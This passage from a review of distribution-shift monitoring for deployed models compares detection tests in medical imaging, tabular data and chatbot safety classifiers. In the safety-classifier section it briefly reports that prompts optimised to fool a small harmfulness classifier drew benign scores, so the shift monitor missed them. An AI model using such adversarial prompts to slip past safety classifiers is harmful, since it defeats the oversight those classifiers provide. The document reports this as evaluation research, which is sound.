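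A shift can also be relevant but harmless by some measures. Badea and colleagues added the same constant to every patient's score for a disease. This changed the predicted probabilities and slightly worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between those probabilities and the outcomes (1 or 0). But it kept the patients in the same order, so the AUROC for the disease did not change.

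Badea and colleagues tested whether a signal computed without labels can predict how much harm a shift does. They fitted a simple formula that predicts the increase in the Brier score from one signal, using nine of ten types of image change and one of two classifiers. They then applied the formula to the tenth type and the other classifier, and repeated this for every combination. The best signal was the shift in the average class probabilities, with a mean error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always predicting the average harm of the nine types used for fitting. Signals from the features had detected 97% of the image changes but predicted harm no better than this baseline.

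The ranking reversed for other measures of harm. When the target was the loss of AUROC, the probability signal's error was 1.63 times the baseline's, while the error of an MMD on the features was 0.57 times the baseline's. The results were similar for the F1 score at a fixed decision threshold. A hospital therefore has to decide which measure of harm matters before it chooses a signal. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, even improved in 22 of the 60 combinations of classifier and image change.

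Both classifiers performed poorly on these X-rays, with AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714. Badea and colleagues had planned to require at least 0.75 but kept both models anyway. Two further networks that met a lower requirement gave similar results for the Brier score, except that the feature signals also beat the baseline this time. All the image changes were simulated, so the study does not show how well any signal would predict harm from a real change of scanner or patients.

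### Harmful and benign shifts in tabular data

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a broader test of whether label-free monitors ignore benign shifts. They studied TabPFN and TabICL, two foundation models for tables. These models take labelled rows together with new ones and predict the missing labels without retraining, so it is impractical to train a second copy to disagree with the first, as Detectron does.

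The monitor CALD briefly retrains only the model's last part, the decoder. It trains the decoder to predict the labels of a small reference set, the anchor, while changing its earlier predictions on the new batch. If the new batch resembles the anchor, these goals conflict and the error on the anchor stays high. If the batch differs from the anchor, the decoder can change its predictions on the batch without affecting those on the anchor much. An anchor error that is unusually low compared with the errors from 50 batches of reference data is therefore evidence of shift.

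The benchmark had 14 datasets, including tabular data and features computed from images and text. Seven shifts counted as harmful because they lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table averages the published results for CALD and six of the 15 methods it was compared with. The second column shows the share of harmful batches that caused an alarm, and the third shows the share of benign batches that did not.

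| Monitor | Harmful batches detected | Benign batches ignored |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| Black-box shift detection on class probabilities | 88% | 47% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| GradOrth, which uses the model's gradients | 76% | 64% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses its features | 65% | 61% |

On TabICL, CALD had the best balance between detecting harmful batches and ignoring benign ones, but it still raised an alarm for 43% of benign batches. A detector using the model's highest class probability, which needs no retraining, caught as many harmful batches. On TabPFN, CALD was no better overall than GradOrth. Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to help choose CALD's learning rate for these results, though they report that a fixed rate gives similar average detection.

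A shift can be easy to detect without harming the model. In the Adult Income data, a benign shift raised accuracy by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 comparison methods raised an alarm for every batch. CALD raised none. On the Bank Marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, CALD raised an alarm for at least 98% of batches. These count as false alarms because the drop is below the limit of 4.8 points, which comes from the sampling error of the accuracy estimates. A bank that could tolerate a loss of only three points would want these alarms.

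Nguyen and colleagues proved that the anchor error decreases when the shift is extreme enough, but none of the ten datasets they checked met the theorem's condition. The conflict between the two training goals weakened under shift on nine of the ten, as the theory predicts. The comparison did not include Detectron or D3M.

### Tracking the error rate with labels

If labels arrive eventually, a monitor can measure harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas test the null hypothesis that the model's error rate in deployment is at most its original error rate plus a tolerance. The same method works for any loss with a known minimum and maximum, including the Brier score.

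The original error rate is an estimate, so the test first computes an upper confidence limit for it. For example, if a model gets 10% of 1,000 held-out cases wrong, the upper limit might be 12.5%. Adding a tolerance of five percentage points gives an alarm level of 17.5%. As labels arrive, the test updates a lower confidence limit for the deployment error rate and raises an alarm when that limit exceeds 17.5%.

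The test recalculates the lower limit after every patient, so it uses a confidence sequence, a series of limits that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. If the upper and lower limits each have a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift.

This caution reduces the test's power. If the true original error rate is 10%, any deployment rate above 15% is harmful by the hospital's definition, but the test will rarely detect a rate between 15% and 17.5%. A larger held-out sample narrows this range, as do confidence limits that adapt to the variance of the errors. In the simulations, these adaptive limits gave earlier alarms than simpler ones.

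If the distribution keeps changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period with few errors can hide a recent rise. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 patients and then jumps to 30%. The average reaches 17.5% only after another 600 patients, and allowing for uncertainty delays detection further. Starting a new test at every observation, as CUSUM does, avoids this problem. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ.

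Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead bet directly against a fixed limit on the expected loss, with few assumptions about how the data change. A simple bet of this kind multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(loss − limit),

where λ sets the size of the bet. With a limit of 15% and λ = 1, each error multiplies the capital by 1.85 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.85. At an error rate of exactly 15%, the bettor gains nothing on average. At 30%, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 42 patients.

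Both methods depend on when and how the labels arrive. For a model that predicts death within two weeks, the labels arrive two weeks late, which adds to the detection delay. If only some cases receive labels, the hospital should choose those cases at random. If doctors order a confirming test only for patients the model flags, the error rate will not include the cases it misses.

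## How the methods compare in practice

Many published detection rates come from the people who designed the winning method. A few studies have instead run several standard tests on the same hospital data, satellite images or chatbot prompts. Their rankings conflict, mostly because the studies used different set-ups, such as different networks to compute the representation and different reference sample sizes.

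### Retinal images

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients in California. They trained a network to grade the eye disease diabetic retinopathy. The network detected between 50% and 79% of the cases that need a specialist, depending on the patients' ethnicity. A clinic that mainly serves one group could therefore get worse results than in the validation study, even though none of its images would look unusual.

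Koch and colleagues compared a classifier two-sample test, an MMD test with a deep kernel, and KS tests on the outputs of the retinopathy classifier. The reference sample contained all kinds of patients, and the deployment sample contained only one subgroup. The table gives the power of the classifier two-sample test and the MMD test at alpha = 0.05, after training on 1,000 images from each sample.

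| Deployment sample | Test | 50 test images | 200 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | Classifier | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Deep kernel | 0.26 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Images of lower quality | Classifier | 0.47 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | Deep kernel | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| One ethnic group | Classifier | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| | Deep kernel | 0.34 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
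| Women | Classifier | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| | Deep kernel | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

With 30,000 training images, the classifier test detected the all-female sample 79% of the time. No other test did this, and doctors cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. The KS tests matched the classifier test on patients with other eye diseases, but missed a sample of only Latin American patients, whose photographs made up 69% of the training images. The false alarm rate stayed near 5% for all three methods.

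This ranking contradicts the results of Liu and colleagues, whose deep kernel beat classifier tests. Koch and colleagues suggest this is because researchers know more about training classifiers than about training deep kernels. The classifier test also used a large standard network on images of 512 by 512 pixels, while the deep kernel used a small one on images of 96 by 96 pixels to save memory. When Koch and colleagues gave the classifier test a similarly small network, its power to detect lower image quality with 500 test images fell from 1.00 to 0.18, below that of the deep kernel. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for using a large network than for preferring classifier tests.

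It also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a shift is harmful. The model was less accurate at assigning one of five grades to patients with other eye diseases than to other patients (84% compared with 87%), but it detected more of the cases that need a specialist (82% compared with 58%).

### Chest radiographs before and during COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest radiographs taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system near Toronto. They ran MMD tests on three representations: 512 numbers from an autoencoder, the outputs of a classifier for 14 findings, and both together. They looked for the pandemic's effect by comparing samples of 500 images from periods about a month apart.

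The combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with some delay. The classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift, but the same result could mean that the shift did little harm. The data cannot show which reading is right. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the average did not measure how well the classifier handled the new disease. A program also extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and its accuracy may have changed. The p-values were not corrected for repeated testing, so some of the alarms may have been false.

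In a second experiment, Kore and colleagues used 4,000 images per sample and replaced a growing share of the deployment sample with patients from one group. Replacing 5% with adults aged 18 to 35 was enough for detection, but it took 30% for patients over 65. Part of the difference comes from how common each group already was. Young adults were 6% of patients, so the first change nearly doubled their share, while the second raised the share of older patients only from 62% to about 73%. A group's initial share does not fully explain how easily a shift is detected, because an increase in inpatients (57% of patients) was easier to detect than one in outpatients (19%).

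Detection depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images per sample, the combined test detected an increase in men once 40% of the deployment sample had been replaced, but with 500, the p-value never fell below 0.1. A small radiology department might need months to collect 4,000 images.

Subasri and colleagues compared several representations and tests on simulated shifts in hospital records, and chose MMD on classifier outputs. In *Failing Loudly*, that combination was the weakest of the MMD tests at 1,000 images. Their detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage. It detected shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and the model's performance then fell for some groups of patients.

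### Satellite images and software libraries

The November 2026 comparison by Almansour and Tonguz used three software libraries. Alibi-Detect and NannyML supplied four batch tests each, and PyTorch-OOD supplied the methods that score single images. Alibi-Detect's Cramér-von Mises test was the most reliable on small windows. It resembles KS but adds up the squared gaps between the two curves instead of taking the largest gap. NannyML's Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, detected few shifts in small windows.

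KS was the only test that both libraries offered, and Alibi-Detect computed it faster. Alibi-Detect's MMD test was even faster because it ran on a GPU. These times don't include the wait for enough images to fill a window.

The same test can also raise alarms at different points in different libraries. Müller, Abdelaal and Stjelja (2024), in *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action*, compared Alibi-Detect, NannyML and a third library, Evidently, on sensor data from buildings. The default rules differ as follows:

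- Alibi-Detect raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.05.
- NannyML splits the data into chunks and raises an alarm if a chunk's statistic is more than three standard deviations from its average in the reference data.
- Evidently tests each column, with a limit of 0.05 for p-values and 0.1 for distances, and reports a shift in the whole dataset only if more than half of the columns have shifted.

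For independent observations, a KS statistic three standard deviations above its average corresponds to a p-value of about 0.009. NannyML's rule would therefore raise about a fifth as many false alarms as Alibi-Detect's, but would also miss more shifts. NannyML's limit widens if the reference data vary from week to week, whereas the p-value doesn't account for that variation. Evidently's default rule would not raise an alarm for the whole dataset if one of 14 sensors broke completely.

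### Tables: KS and MMD swap places

Singh also measured detection by gradually raising the ages in the census data by up to 20 years and leaving the other 13 features unchanged. KS tests detected up to 90% of the shifted days, and a domain classifier detected at most 46%. MMD with default settings detected almost none. One likely reason is that the features were on very different scales. The census data include a sampling weight that is typically in the hundreds of thousands, and Singh's list of preprocessing steps does not mention rescaling. Without rescaling, a 20-year change in age would barely affect the distance between two people's records.

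Pullu and colleagues found the opposite on a real table of 137.5 million rows from an online retailer. They simulated drift by attaching an artificial label to each row and then altering some of the data. Ordinary MMD would be far too slow at this size, so they used an approximation that turns each row into 200 random wave-like features and compares the averages. Its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of rows. Averaged over four types of strong drift, it detected 80.4% of cases with 3.2% false alarms.

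KS tests raised an alarm every time, with or without drift, because some columns were identifiers. The reference and current samples were drawn in different ways, so their identifiers always differed. When the drift changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels, neither the fast MMD test nor the best alternative reliably detected it.

KS tests can work well on suitable columns. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for overseeing medical AI, tested a score based on KS tests of 34 patient features. The score raised no false alarms on 100 batches from the original hospital and flagged every batch from a second hospital once batches reached 500 patients. With only 100 batches, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 3%.

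### Safety classifiers for chatbots

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested monitors for classifiers that score how likely a chatbot prompt is to be harmful. Two of the four classifiers were small networks, and the other two were language models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 prompts from one of five shifted collections.

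The main monitor used a KS statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. Leong set the alarm threshold from 50 streams without a shift. Four classifiers, five shifts, two window lengths and 20 random seeds gave 800 cases, of which 86.8% counted as detections. In the other 106, the monitor did raise an alarm, but either it did so before the shift began or it also raised one on a matching stream without a shift. False alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across the classifiers. With windows of 100, the average delay was 40 prompts.

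Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and all of the reference prompts were benign, so any working safety classifier should score the two sets differently. This makes the shift much easier to detect than, say, a new topic among harmless prompts. For one of the shifts, Leong had hidden harmful passages in long texts, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters, so two thirds of these examples contained only harmless text.

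A separate trial used prompts optimised to fool one of the small classifiers. The classifier gave most of them benign-looking scores, and its monitor missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs.

An MMD test on the classifiers' embeddings detected all 120 shifted streams, with false alarm rates of 0% to 10%. Each rate comes from only 30 windows, so 10% means three false alarms. MMD also had an easier task than KS, because Leong tested it only on windows that lay entirely after the change, while the KS windows could contain both old and new prompts.

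A conformal scan kept false alarms at or below 1% for every classifier. It starts a new bet at each prompt and keeps the latest 50 running. Leong measured the false alarm rate on streams drawn from the same 500 scores used as the reference set. The scan has no proven guarantee over a long stream. When the share of shifted prompts rose gradually to 30%, the scan detected 57% of shifts on Llama Guard and 77% on ShieldGemma, while KS detected all of them. When the share rose to 20%, the scan detected 13% on Llama Guard and 30% on ShieldGemma, while KS detected 97% and 100%.

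Ordinary variety in the prompts was a bigger problem for KS. When the benign prompts for one small classifier came from several sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the same mixture of prompts lowered the rate to 2.6%.

In a simulation of shifts that affect a small, constant share of prompts, the KS test reached 80% power only when at least 20% of the prompts had shifted. CUSUM needed 4%, but took about 930 prompts to raise an alarm. CUSUM's false alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear, because it rose to 100% in one run and hardly changed in another.

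### Where the numbers cannot be compared

Three studies changed the sex ratio of the patients and got very different results. Roschewitz and colleagues detected 85% of such changes with 250 chest X-rays, using MMD on self-supervised features. Kore and colleagues needed 4,000 chest X-rays and a large change, using MMD on different features. Koch and colleagues needed 30,000 retinal images to train a classifier test. The encoders, the size of the change and the body part imaged all differed, so these results cannot show which test is best.

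Even within one study, an unequal comparison can make the wrong method look better. In Leong's study, a betting test detected a partial shift in 10 of 10 streams and KS detected it in 4 of 10, but the betting test used the average of 500 reference scores and KS had only 100 scores. With the same 500, KS also detected the shift in all ten streams, and sooner than the betting test. The published comparison of monitoring-by-betting with fixed monitors has a similar weakness.

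Detection rates also mean little without false alarm rates, which the satellite study did not measure for its batch tests. On the retailer's table, KS detected every drift only because it always raised an alarm. An alarm may also be unwanted even when the change is real. For example, the feature test of Badea and colleagues responded to changes that did not affect any output.

None of these trials included a conditional test. The evidence for conditional tests comes mostly from the people who designed them, and the results vary with the data. Kulinski and colleagues used simulated sensor streams with windows of 200 observations. Recall was 0.99 when the sensors were linked in a ring, but 0.13 when every sensor was linked to every other.

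### The three families side by side

The table omits detection rates because they are not comparable. The first three rows are two-sample tests, the next two are conditional tests and the last three are conformal tests.

| Method | Question | Data and labels | Assumptions | Guarantee | Blind spot | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on outputs or features | Has any single number changed its distribution? | Two samples, no deployment labels | Independent observations | False alarm rate at most alpha per batch | Changes only in relations between features, or in very few inputs | Very low |
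| MMD on features | Has the joint distribution of the features changed? | Two samples, no labels | Independent observations | Same as KS | Changes much smaller than the kernel width, or lost by the encoder | Grows with the square of the sample size, unless approximated |
| Classifier or deep-kernel test | Can a network learn to tell the samples apart? | Larger samples, split for training and testing, no labels | Independent observations | Same as KS | Subtle shifts with too little training data | Training a network for each comparison |
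| Score-function test | Which feature no longer fits the others? | Two tables, no labels | An accurate density model | Approximate, from resampling | Relations the model cannot represent | Low with a normal model, higher with a neural network |
| Test of labels given inputs | Has the relation between inputs and labels changed? | Labels in both samples | An accurate model of the labels or of how the inputs shifted | At most alpha, plus any error in the model | Weak when inputs have many irrelevant dimensions | Moderate to high |
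| Conformal martingale | Has the stream changed since monitoring began? | A stream, with labels only if the score needs them | Exchangeable data before the change | Limited probability of ever raising a false alarm | Shifts present from the start, late shifts, and shifts that leave the score unchanged | Low |
| The same with restarts (CUSUM, Shiryaev-Roberts) | Has the stream changed recently? | Same as the plain martingale | Same as the plain martingale | Minimum average run length | Shifts present from the start, and shifts that leave the score unchanged | Low |
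| WATCH | Has the stream changed in a way that reweighting cannot absorb? | A labelled stream | An accurate density ratio | Either conformal guarantee, if the ratio is correct | Confuses a changed relation with covariate shift when both occur | Low to moderate |

### A worked decision

A hospital runs a pneumonia classifier on 100 chest X-rays a day, one per patient. It has stored the classifier's outputs and a self-supervised encoder's features from a year in which the classifier worked well. Radiologists can check 50 random X-rays a week, and staff have time to investigate about three false alarms a year. The hospital is worried about a new scanner, a change in its patients and sudden faults.

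With so few labels, WATCH and tests of labels given inputs would react slowly. The methods in the first two rows of the table fit better. Every week, the hospital can run KS tests on the outputs, which respond well to changes in disease prevalence, and an MMD test on the features, which responds better to a new scanner. A batch of 700 X-rays covers a whole week, so differences between weekdays and weekends do not cause alarms. A small change in the sex ratio would probably go unnoticed in a batch of this size.

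The hospital sets the thresholds from past weeks to allow for normal variation between weeks. Three weeks from different seasons serve as the reference sample, and a test raises an alarm if a new week's statistic exceeds those of all 49 other past weeks. If the weeks are exchangeable, two tests together raise about two false alarms a year. Alarms will be more likely in a bad flu season than in July.

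Weekly tests could leave a broken scanner unnoticed for days. To catch sudden faults, the hospital adds a conformal martingale with restarts, which scores each X-ray by its distance from the reference features. With an average run length of 36,500 X-rays, this monitor adds about one false alarm a year. In the wine experiments, similar monitors needed about 50 observations to detect the shift, which is half a day's X-rays here, though other shifts could take longer to detect. The hospital should replay the stored year in its original order to check how many alarms the seasons alone would cause.

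A classifier test is less suitable for weekly use. In the retinal trial, it needed 1,000 training images and 200 test images to detect lower quality reliably, and the hospital here takes 12 days to collect that many X-rays. After an alarm, though, the test can pick out the most unusual images for a radiologist. A score-function test on exposure settings, patient age and other recorded details may help find the cause, if the hospital first removes exam numbers and other identifiers.

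The 50 weekly labels show whether the classifier is making more mistakes. If the true error rate is 30%, a test that bets against a rate of 15% typically raises an alarm after about 42 labels, less than a week's supply. If the true rate is 20%, the test takes about 330 labels, or nearly seven weeks, even with the best bet size. The radiologists should therefore check more X-rays whenever one of the label-free tests raises an alarm.

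*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that monitored two commercial chest X-ray products at two hospital trusts in the British health service. The platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the second trust's data, so they could report on inputs and outputs only for the first. The pneumonia hospital would need to keep at least a year of features and outputs.

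Luis and colleagues also asked readers to accept or reject the AI's findings over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other, and the researchers think the rise may mean that readers were coming to rely on the AI. The radiologists should therefore label the 50 weekly X-rays before seeing the classifier's answer.
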